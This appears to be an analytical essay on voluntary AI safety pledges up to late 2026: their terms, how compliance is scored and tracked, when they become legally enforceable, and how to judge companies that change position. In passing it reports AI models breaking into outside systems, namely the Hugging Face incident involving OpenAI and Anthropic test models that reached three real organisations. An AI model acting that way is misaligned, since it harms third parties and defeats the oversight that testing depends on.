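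The third pledge dates from 29 September 2026. It has two titles in press reports, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote the draft, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though they attended the lunch where the others agreed on it.

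Each company promised to set up internal controls, with a team to make sure they work, an independent auditor to assess them and a board committee to review the results. The controls must monitor models both during training and after release, and prevent them from hacking other systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. These requirements would cover the kind of incident OpenAI had in July.

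Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Any voluntary promise is morally binding, so the phrase added no way to enforce this one. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no enforcement mechanism. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard also noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

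The accord became more specific on 3 December, when the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. Anyone will be able to check in January whether a company has named an auditor, which is an improvement on most pledges. But there is no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the company doesn't have to publish the findings.

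A White House task force oversees the accord. In October it told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. LaCasse pointed out in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that two months later it was still unknown what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

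The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are barely a promise to a government. King Charles brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions on international affairs, published the ten principles after confidential talks. Most are too broad to break, such as the principle that the benefits and burdens of AI "should be shared fairly". The practical implications attached to them are more useful, such as that someone affected by a high-stakes AI decision about their health or a court case should be able to take it to a human, according to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026).

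It isn't clear who has signed the principles. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors but doesn't list signatories. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes guidelines "developed with" the companies, while LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls several of them signatories. The difference matters because a company that only helped draft a text has not promised to follow it.

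| Pledge | Companies | Main promises | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Testing, security, public reports, labels for AI content | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first | A safety framework with thresholds; no development if risk stays intolerable | Frameworks by February 2025 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
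| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No official list | Ten broad principles | None |

### How researchers score compliance

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) is the most systematic attempt to measure compliance with the 2023 pledge. It turned the eight commitments into detailed criteria and scored all 16 companies on what they had made public. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

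In a simplified example of such a score, researchers divide the promise to test models into four criteria: the company tests its own models, it hires outside testers, the tests cover biological and cyber risks, and it publishes the results. A company that has publicly documented meeting the first three criteria scores 75% for that commitment, and the researchers then average its scores across all the commitments. If the company never mentions its outside testers, its score drops to 50%, however good they are. The criteria don't measure the testers' quality, so a company that hires poor ones and describes them in a blog post still scores 75%.

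The result on weight security is hard to interpret because a zero means that a company published nothing that met the criteria, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. The 17% average is strong evidence that the public can't tell whether the companies have kept the promise, though only weak evidence that their security is bad. The companies could fix this by letting an outside auditor confirm that they have kept it.

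In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute at New York University, wrote to companies that had signed the White House commitments or a separate accord on AI in elections. It asked what they had done about each numbered promise.

In Amazon's reply, Schrantz (2025) described the company's invisible watermarks for AI-generated images and its tests of Nova models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Amazon did not go through the commitments one by one, although the Brennan Center had asked it to. It had promised to protect unreleased model weights, but its comments on security were mostly about customers' data and did not mention the weights.

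Google did answer by number, and some of its evidence was specific. For example, it had extended its watermarking tool to text and video and helped set up a $10 million fund for safety research. It was less convincing on its promise to share information about dangerous capabilities. Its examples included contributing to a government project that widens access to AI research and signing the Seoul commitments, but signing new commitments doesn't show that Google kept this one.

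Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index judge how well a company manages risk, whether or not it promised to. No company got more than a C+ in the summer 2026 edition. For the 2025 editions, the institute collected evidence on more than 30 indicators in six areas from public documents and a questionnaire, and independent experts used it to assign letter grades. Experts can consider whether a safeguard is any good, which a checklist can't easily capture, but another panel might grade the same evidence differently. OpenAI's 83% is consistent with its C in the index, because a company can publish most of what it promised in 2023 and still have safeguards that experts find inadequate.

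All of these methods depend heavily on what companies disclose, but the most important facts about their conduct often come from other sources. For example, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face incident. The report was based on internal emails, which people scoring public documents could not have seen.

Sometimes a company doesn't know that what it tells a government is wrong. Anthropic told three of its models during tests that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the models got into the systems of three real organisations, starting in April 2026, and that Anthropic discovered this only in late July. Anthropic could therefore have answered a questionnaire honestly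 in June and still given a false picture of its testing.

### Did Google break its promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro?

On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties used an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI to accuse Google DeepMind of violating its international commitments on AI safety. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without publishing details of its safety tests, and published a short report on the model about three weeks later. The signatories thought this set a dangerous precedent and asked Google to clarify its commitment.

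Google told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute and outside experts such as Apollo Research, but confirmed that the institute had received it only after the release. Google had described the March version as experimental, which implied that a full report could wait.

Google probably did not break a promise by giving the institute the model late. Under the Seoul text, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how governments are involved "if at all", so Google could have given the institute no access.

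The delay in publishing is harder to defend. Google had promised the White House to publish reports on all significant new public releases, including the safety evaluations it had carried out. Such reports are meant to let people judge a model's risks before they rely on it, and the public was already using this one. Calling the model experimental did not reduce their exposure. Google acted against the purpose of its promise, though arguably not its wording, since the pledge set no deadline and Google can argue that three weeks was soon enough. Future pledges could prevent this argument by requiring the report on or before the day of release.

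### Anthropic's website and the detection of silent edits

In early March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed wording about the 2023 White House commitments from its transparency site without announcing the change. The wording included promises to share information about AI risks and to research bias. President Trump had taken office six weeks earlier and revoked Biden's main order on AI, so it looked as if Anthropic was adjusting to the new administration.

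Anthropic replied that it remained committed to the pledge, that other parts of the site still showed what it was doing, and that it would add a section to make clear how that work related to the pledge. Deleting a description of a pledge does not withdraw the pledge, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic stopped acting on it, so the deletion was neither a reversal nor a breach. But people were right to ask, because a company that wanted its commitments to lapse quietly would start in much the same way. When Google dropped its weapons ban, by contrast, it posted a dated notice.

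Watchdogs catch edits like this by keeping their own copies of companies' policies. A program downloads the policy pages at regular intervals, removes the menus and formatting, and compares the text with the previous copy. If a company changes "we will" to "we may" in a 40-page document, the program highlights the change, which most readers would miss. A person then has to decide whether the change matters, since most edits are trivial. The Midas Project monitors AI companies' policies this way. Public archives such as the Wayback Machine can supply older copies and independent proof of the earlier wording.

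This method can date an edit only to the period between two saved copies. If a program saves a page every Sunday and finds a change, the company could have made it on any day that week. This uncertainty can be serious if the company also released a model that week, because whether it broke its promise may depend on which came first. The method also can't detect when a company stops keeping a promise but leaves it online.

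### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Courts generally can't force a company to honour a summit pledge, but they can act if it makes false statements about what it is doing. SB 53, California's frontier safety law, is the most direct example. It requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. It also prohibits such statements about their models' catastrophic risks and how they manage those risks, unless the company spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The attorney general can seek fines for violations.

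A developer that voluntarily writes "outside experts test every model before release" into its framework is legally required to follow through. If it skips the tests, it breaks the law, and falsely claiming to have followed the framework is a second violation. The law also limits silent edits by requiring developers to publish and explain material changes within 30 days. It doesn't cover a promise to the White House unless the company copies that promise into its framework.

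In February 2026, the Midas Project tried to use the law against OpenAI, accusing it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The attorney general has not publicly brought a case. The dispute suggests that companies can avoid liability by writing vague frameworks, so a court ruling on how to read an unclear one would be valuable.

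Outside California, the main tool is consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. The commission has often applied this rule to voluntary privacy promises. In 2011, for example, Google settled charges that it had broken its own privacy policy when it launched the social network Buzz, and agreed to outside privacy audits for 20 years.

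The FTC also applies the rule to claims about AI. In August 2026, it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total, after accusing them of deceiving customers about what an "Active Listening" marketing service did (FTC, 2026). A safety pledge is harder to fit into the same law than a claim about a paid product, because the commission would have to show that the pledge mattered to customers, who may not be the people most at risk from a dangerous model. A bank choosing an AI supplier may well care whether outsiders have tested the model, but a student who wants help with an essay has probably never heard of the pledge.

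The commission may soon test these limits. It has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over consumer and safety risks, according to Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026). The article relays a CNBC report that the agency was preparing to request documents and executives' testimony. Brinsa argues that the investigation could turn voluntary safety statements into evidence. Zweifel-Keegan adds in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that companies are also liable for what their AI agents do.

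The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the White House task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). This makes him well placed to learn whether companies are keeping the September accord. But he could be reluctant to bring a case, because he would have to investigate the same companies whose cooperation the task force needs.

Securities law gives investors another remedy, and it has covered more of the industry since Anthropic joined Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia on the stock market in November. Investors who sue for fraud generally have to show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that they lost money as a result. Companies face stricter rules for statements in share offering documents, where investors usually don't have to prove intent.

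Companies take the most legal risk when they make specific claims, such as "outside experts tested this model in May", because these can be proved false. Courts tend to dismiss a statement like "we take safety seriously" as vague optimism. Companies also protect themselves by disclosing risks, as Anthropic did when it warned in its prospectus, according to Duball, that the autonomous abilities of its models could increase the potential for harm. A shareholder could hardly claim to have been unaware of that risk. In 2024, two investment advisers paid the US markets regulator a combined $400,000 in penalties for exaggerating their use of AI, though neither case was about safety.

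No regulator or court is publicly known to have penalised an AI developer for breaking a voluntary safety pledge. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in the class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident instead accuse the company of violating California's computer fraud law, which applies whether or not OpenAI had promised anything. Suing under such a law is probably the better approach for people whom a model has already harmed, since they don't have to prove that anyone relied on a pledge.

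A company can usually avoid liability for a broken promise by changing its policy before it acts, provided it stops advertising the old one. But in 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold children's reading courses, for revising its privacy policy and then applying the new terms to data that customers had given it under the old ones. A business that signed a long contract with an AI developer because of a safety promise might try a similar argument. Members of the public would find it much harder, because they gave the developer nothing in return for its promise.

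## How to judge a change of position

Most changes companies have made to their AI promises were lawful, so the law rarely settles whether a company was right to make them. Critics usually ask instead whether the company kept its word, whether its new position is better for safety, or whether anyone should believe its next promise. These questions can lead to different judgments of the same change, because a company might break its word and make people safer, or keep a promise that has become harmful.

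### Who can release a promiser

Philosophers disagree about why promises bind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains. In T. M. Scanlon's influential account, breaking a promise amounts to deceiving the person you made it to. Suppose you deliberately lead someone to expect you to do something, knowing that they want to be sure of it, and you both understand this. Under Scanlon's Principle F, you must then do it unless they consent to your not doing it or you have a "special justification".

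Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause training fits this description fairly well, since the company wrote "we commit" in a public document about catastrophic risks. It is much harder to say who could have consented to its removal, because the promise reassured employees, governments and the public, and nobody can speak for all of them. Anthropic's own consent would not count. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that a person "bound to himselfe onely, is not bound", because anyone who can impose an obligation can also lift it.

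In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered the similar problem of a promise to someone who has died or cannot be reached. He wrote that if circumstances have changed a great deal, most people would say the promiser should do what the recipient would have wanted. He admitted that this makes the duty very vague, because it is hard to know what someone would have wanted in a situation they never faced.

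Sidgwick thought that promisers generally could not replace what they had promised with something they thought would work better. Someone who has pledged a particular means is ordinarily still bound to it, even if they come to doubt that it serves the recipient's purpose. This weakens a common defence of revised AI policies, that the company is as committed to safety as ever and has found a better way to pursue it. Anthropic, for example, promised to pause under certain conditions, which is more specific than promising to reduce risk in whatever way it thinks best.

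Some people believe that every promise has an unspoken condition that circumstances stay roughly the same. Sidgwick objected that this makes the duty to keep a promise much less definite. The objection is especially strong for AI because the technology changes so quickly that a company can nearly always point to something that was different when it made the promise.

Hobbes had a stricter rule that is more useful here. He was writing about agreements in which one side fears that the other will not perform. He held that only something arising after the agreement could excuse a party from it, because a fact that did not stop someone from promising can't later excuse them from performing. By this test, rivals' carelessness was a poor excuse for Anthropic, which had discussed careless rivals in its 2023 policy and said that their conduct did not justify its own. Anthropic had a better excuse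 in the discovery that tests often could not show whether a model was dangerous, because the policy had depended on tests giving fairly clear results.

Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Competition might have grown far enough beyond what anyone expected to count as a new fact, but the company would need to show that, since it already had strong competitors in 2023.

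The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a promise gives you a reason to do what you promised and another reason to disregard most of the considerations against doing it. A company that promises to pause knows that it will lose money and time by pausing, so those losses alone can't justify breaking the promise. Under Raz's view, more serious reasons still could.

Sidgwick described a reason of this kind. Suppose you promise someone something and then come to believe that it will injure them, as poison would, but they still insist on having it. Surely nobody would say that you must hand it over. Anthropic's argument that a lone pause would leave the most careless developers in the lead has the same structure, because the company claims that keeping the promise would harm the people it was meant to protect. If that is true, it is a strong justification. However, Sidgwick could not say where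 to draw the line in less extreme cases, when the promiser and the recipient disagree about what is harmful. Anthropic's claim also can't be tested as poison can, because nobody can run the AI race twice, and the company benefits if people believe it.

A company can fairly change a promise on its own if it reserved the power to do so and the change is of a kind it told people to expect. For larger changes, it should seek something as close to consent as it can get. It could publish the proposed change well before it takes effect, invite objections from people who relied on the promise, and ask an independent body to judge whether circumstances have really changed. This would take a few weeks, which is a short delay when the promise being withdrawn is about catastrophic risk.

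Some public pledges may be closer to oaths than to promises. The philosopher Kyle Fruh argues that an oath has no recipient. Such a pledge would be at least as hard to escape as a promise, because nobody could release the company from it.

The theories also differ on who has been wronged. Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that a promise invites people to plan around it, and that breaking it wrongs them only if they suffer some loss. Scanlon does not require a loss. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pause promise would have a good complaint under either theory, but someone who merely found the promise reassuring would have one only under Scanlon's.

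### Whether the new position is safer

Judging a change by its consequences means comparing what the company does under the new position with what it would have done under the old one. If the company was unlikely to comply with the old position, the comparison should not assume perfect compliance.

For example, suppose a pause would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, but the company has only a one in ten chance of going through with it. The promise then reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points on average. If the company replaces it with disclosure rules that reduce the risk by 0.2 points, people are safer. These numbers are invented, but they show how Karnofsky could be right that little was lost when Anthropic dropped its pause promise.

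But a promise can also reduce risk before anyone has to act on it. It can encourage rivals to make similar promises, and it gives employees something to cite when they object to a decision, as Google's weapons ban did. Counting only the pauses that a promise would have caused therefore undervalues it.

A change can also be good for safety when the company's motives are doubtful. In Illinois, OpenAI switched from supporting a bill limiting developers' liability to supporting one requiring outside audits. This was probably an improvement, even if the company acted mainly to escape criticism. The inconsistency hardly matters for safety, except that it makes OpenAI's next position harder to predict.

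A change of position is hard to judge by its consequences because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If Anthropic's models never cause a catastrophe, the company may have been right to drop the pause, or it may have been lucky. It is fairer to judge a decision by the evidence available when the company made it. But the company holds much of that evidence, so outsiders who judge only by consequences often rely on the company's own estimate.

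### Why a company may break a promise it meant

A plan can be the best choice when someone makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even if they have learned nothing new and still want the same things. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with a government that does not want anyone to build houses on a flood plain and says it will not build dams to protect them. But people know that once the houses are there, protecting them will be the better choice, so they build. A law against building there would have saved the government the cost of the dams.

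Kydland and Prescott's second example is patents. The prospect of a patent encourages people to invent. Once an invention exists, the public would gain from letting everyone copy it, so a government that always did what was best at the time would cancel the patent. Inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent.

The underlying mathematics is short. Let S be society's welfare, x₁ the decisions people make today and π₂ the policy the government will choose tomorrow. Let D be the effect on S of a small change in π₂ from tomorrow onwards, and V the value to society of a small change in x₁, including its later effects. Because people act today on what they expect tomorrow, the best plan satisfies

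D + (∂x₁/∂π₂) × V = 0.

By tomorrow, x₁ is already fixed, so the government ignores the second term and chooses the policy for which D = 0. The two policies are the same only if people's expectations don't affect what they do today, or if what they do today doesn't affect welfare.

A safety promise may help a company recruit cautious researchers and win the trust of officials. By the time the promise requires a pause, the researchers have already joined and the officials have already made their decisions, so pausing would mostly hurt the company. The company will then be tempted to avoid the pause, even if its leaders were sincere when they made the promise. A broken promise is therefore weak evidence that the leaders were lying when they made it.

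The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's 2004 Nobel Prize calls the time consistency problem "fundamental" to many policy decisions. They proposed binding policymakers with rules, and the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that rules make announcements credible. A safety framework binds a company only partly if the company can rewrite it.

A simple game shows how reputation can affect whether companies keep their pledges. Two companies have each pledged to pause. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A company therefore gains 1 by breaking its pledge, whatever its rival does. But if breaking the pledge also damages the company's reputation, and this lowers its payoff by 1.5, it loses 0.5 overall.

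| One company's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pledge | 3 | 0 |
| Break it at no cost to reputation | 4 | 1 |
| Break it at a cost of 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Keep it, with the stakes doubled | 6 | 0 |
| Break it at a cost of 1.5, with the stakes doubled | 6.5 | 0.5 |

At the original stakes, the damage to their reputations is enough to make both companies keep their pledges. If the stakes double, a company gains 2 by breaking its pledge, and the same damage no longer deters it. Its leaders may be just as honest as before, but they have more to gain. So a company that kept its word when a pause set it back a week has not shown that it would do so when a pause might lose it the lead.

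A pledge is even weaker if the company can withdraw it in advance. Suppose people are more forgiving of a company that openly withdraws its pledge before racing, so that it loses only 0.5 in reputation. Since it gains 1 from racing, the company will withdraw whenever it foresees the temptation to race, and the pledge will hold only when the temptation is unexpected. People who want pledges to hold should therefore be less forgiving of a withdrawal that comes just before the pledge would have required something difficult.

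The game leaves out much of the real situation. It has only two players, but there are at least five frontier developers. Each player makes one all-or-nothing choice, while real companies can pause for six weeks and then decide again. The players meet only once, so neither can punish the other later. They know what they stand to gain, and they cannot learn that a pause was a mistake. The payoffs cover only the companies, although the public would suffer most from a catastrophe. The game also treats the damage to a company's reputation as fixed, but in reality it depends on how people react and on what other companies do, since no single developer stands out if all of them weaken their promises at about the same time.

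Anthropic's reversal may also have reduced how much other companies would lose by breaking their own commitments. Mowshowitz asked, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" If people stop believing safety promises, a company that breaks one disappoints nobody and loses little. This is also a puzzle for Scanlon's theory that promises bind because of the expectations they create. He discussed a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep another. Under the theory, the friend seems to have no duty to keep his next promise, yet it would be odd if breaking promises often enough made it acceptable.

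### How people judge inconsistency

Researchers have measured this damage to reputation mainly for politicians. The political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling showed people two candidates' past and present positions on abortion and on taxes for the wealthy, then asked them to choose between the candidates. When only one candidate had changed position, the consistent one won 57% to 43% on average, according to The Stanford Review's *A Guide to Flip-Flopping*.

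People were also less likely to believe that a candidate would act on a new position. If a candidate had always wanted to raise taxes on the rich, 84% of respondents believed the candidate would try to. If the candidate had previously wanted to cut those taxes, only 54% did, and 36% expected no change. This is relevant to companies that move towards caution. People have reason to trust OpenAI's support for mandatory testing less than they would if the company had never asked for a purely voluntary scheme.

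Pledges can bind politicians more tightly than ordinary statements. In another set of survey experiments, described by The American Prospect (2012), Tomz and Van Houweling studied the "No New Taxes" pledge that many American politicians have signed. Even voters who disagreed with the pledge punished a politician for breaking it. The effect persisted when the scenario combined the new taxes with spending cuts and used the money to reduce the deficit, at a time when the national debt was a major worry. The researchers warned that a pledge can stop politicians from responding when public opinion changes. A badly designed AI pledge could constrain a company in a similar way.

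The journalist Ezra Klein pointed out that voters in the experiments knew almost nothing else about the politicians, so a popular senator might survive a broken pledge more easily. AI companies are in a similar position, since someone who likes ChatGPT may not care much what OpenAI promised in 2023.

A good explanation can remove most of the damage from changing position. *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning* (Robison, 2016) reports two experiments with American adults. In the first, 1,550 people read about an anonymous candidate's position on an immigration bill. In the second, 1,078 people read about a member of Congress and a patent bill. Participants then rated the politician on qualities such as intelligence and leadership. The table compares these ratings with the ratings for a consistent candidate in the first experiment, and for a politician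 whose record the text did not mention in the second.

| What the politician did | Change in rating, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Experiment 1: switched without explanation | −0.30 |
| Experiment 1: switched after weighing good and bad effects | −0.26 |
| Experiment 1: switched for the sake of fairness to society | −0.15 |
| Experiment 2: switched without explanation | −0.40 |
| Experiment 2: switched as a matter of conscience | −0.15 |
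| Experiment 2: switched because of new information | −0.04 |

Citing new information removed almost all of the damage from changing position, although people who read that explanation still thought political motives had mattered more than policy ones. Participants heard no opponent dispute the explanation, so it would probably help less in a real argument. Even so, companies have a strong incentive to say that new facts changed their minds, whether or not that is true. Robison also found that a politician whom fact-checkers had cleared of switching still scored 0.28 standard deviations lower than one who had never been accused. This is a good reason to check the wording of a promise before accusing a company of breaking it.

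Doherty, Dowling and Miller found in *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?* that the penalty for changing position varied by issue and faded with time. Gooch (2022) cites research showing that people do not punish a politician for moving towards their own view. But in Tomz and Van Houweling's data, a candidate who switched to the popular side on taxes gained only about 15 points, far fewer than the 43 that the position's popularity alone would have predicted.

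In 15 online experiments with more than 5,500 Americans, participants thought leaders who changed their minds were more hypocritical and less worthy of support if they had first defended their position on moral rather than practical grounds. Tamar Kreps and her colleagues ran the experiments, according to the American Psychological Association. The University of Utah describes scenarios about politicians' positions on the death penalty and same-sex marriage. Surprise may partly explain the harsher judgment. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprising Role of … Surprise … in Hypocrisy* (2023) reports that moral reversals seem especially bad because people do not expect them. Fradera, who writes for the British Psychological Society's research digest, suggests that leaders may sense this danger, which could explain why they often avoid taking moral positions. If these results apply to companies, a company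 that presents a safety promise as a matter of principle will be judged more harshly for dropping it than one that presents the same promise as sensible engineering.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes studies by Jillian Jordan and three colleagues at Yale on why people dislike hypocrites. In the first, 619 people read about misconduct such as cheating in an exam or missing a deadline on a team project. They thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only if they did not know how that character behaved. Evidently, people assume that someone who condemns a wrong doesn't commit it.

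In a later study, researchers tested "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit they sometimes do it themselves. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing without condemning it. Confessing to an unrelated wrong did not help, so the confession has to correct the false impression created by the condemnation. By this standard, a company that calls for a slowdown while openly saying it will keep building is less hypocritical than one that lets people believe it will stop.

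However, this kind of honesty can be unpopular. Research summarised by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology found that admitting to moral nuance can hurt people's reputations more than hypocrisy does. This may help explain why companies make absolute promises. "We will pause" sounds better than "we will probably pause unless our rivals are close behind", even if the second is more accurate.

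A broken promise may also lose more support than a kept promise gains. *Asymmetric Accountability* describes two survey experiments, with 13,000 and 10,000 participants, on a government's real election pledges. Broken pledges often affected people's judgments more than fulfilled ones, and fulfilling a pledge could lose more support among opponents than it gained among supporters. A company that expected similar reactions would have good reason to promise as little as possible.

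None of these experiments concerned an AI company. The general tendencies probably still apply, because people have the same reasons to distrust a company that changes its position without explanation, but the sizes of the effects probably differ. Voters can punish a politician at the next election, but many people who worry about frontier AI are not customers of the companies that build it, so they can't punish those companies by taking their business elsewhere. An AI company most needs the trust of its researchers, its investors and the officials who regulate it. They know far more about its history than someone who has just read a paragraph about "Candidate A", so a convenient explanation should be less likely to satisfy them.

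Fritz argues in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* that such experiments also leave out much of what people use to tell a real change of mind from a pretence. Someone who becomes a vegan after learning about factory farms is inconsistent over time but not a hypocrite. Whether someone is a hypocrite depends on what they believe, which others have to infer from how they behave. Fritz does not cover business leaders, because they work under different constraints. A company also has no single mind to change, so its conduct is even more important as evidence.

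### Five questions and the main cases

Five questions draw these standards together:

- Was the original promise conditional, and did the condition fail?
- Did the company change the promise before it began to bind?
- Does the stated reason rest on facts that the company did not know when it made the promise?
- Does the change serve the company's interest?
- Did the company do anything costly that it would have avoided if its stated reason were a pretext?

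The table applies them to seven cases. Two of them, Anthropic's support for a slowdown and OpenAI's switch in Illinois, were changes towards caution.

| Change | Conditional? | Before it bound? | New facts? | In its interest? | Costly act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google drops its weapons ban, 2025 | No | No, it had applied since 2018 | Few about weapons | Yes, military contracts | Not then; it left a $100 million drone contest in 2026 |
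| Anthropic narrows a security standard, 2025 | No | Yes, by eight days | No | Yes, it avoided a possible delay | It applied the rest of the standard |
| Anthropic drops its pause promise, 2026 | Only for extreme cases in 2023; on rivals from 2024 | Yes, as far as is known | Some, about testing | Yes | New reporting duties |
| Musk builds xAI after asking for a pause, 2023 | The letter asked all key developers to pause | It never bound him | No | Yes | No |
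| Venture firms' pledge appears to lapse | No | No clear date | No reason given | Yes, fewer checks | None known |
| OpenAI drops a liability shield and backs audits in Illinois, 2026 | No promise | No promise | Mainly public criticism | Partly, it wanted matching state laws | Yearly audits from 2028 |
| Anthropic backs a slowdown and delays pretraining, 2026 | The delay, no; joint limits, yes | No earlier promise to race | Yes, faster progress and the Hugging Face incident | Partly, rules could burden rivals more | At least six weeks of pretraining |

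Adding these answers up into a score would be a mistake because they bear on different standards. Whether a promise was conditional matters a great deal in judging whether the company kept its word, but very little in judging whether the public is now safer. Promise-keeping is also little help in judging the Illinois case, because OpenAI had not promised anyone that it would support the liability shield.

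Self-interest appears in every row of the table, so it can't be enough to condemn a change. Companies rarely do what they expect will hurt them, and a change that helps a company may also be right. But self-interest does justify asking for better evidence for the stated reason. This applies equally to changes toward more caution, since Anthropic would gain if new rules burdened its rivals more than itself.

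The timing of a change is easy to misread. Anthropic changed both of its promises before either clearly bound the company. It removed the pause promise in a full public rewrite with a long explanation. It made a much smaller change to the security standard, but so close to the launch that people had almost no time to object.

New facts are the easiest explanation for a company to abuse, because people forgive it most readily. A company can make this explanation more convincing by stating in advance which findings would change its policy, and in which direction. Anthropic's reasons for supporting a slowdown rely more on new facts than its reasons for dropping the pause. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, so nobody could have cited it that January, but careless competitors were already a familiar problem in 2023.

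A real sacrifice is the hardest evidence to fake, but outsiders can judge its size only if they know what the company would otherwise have done. Musk gave up nothing by signing the 2023 letter. Anthropic appears to have given up much more by delaying pretraining, provided that the original schedule was real. If the company extends the delay in January while a rival is pulling ahead, that will be better evidence of a change of mind than any essay.
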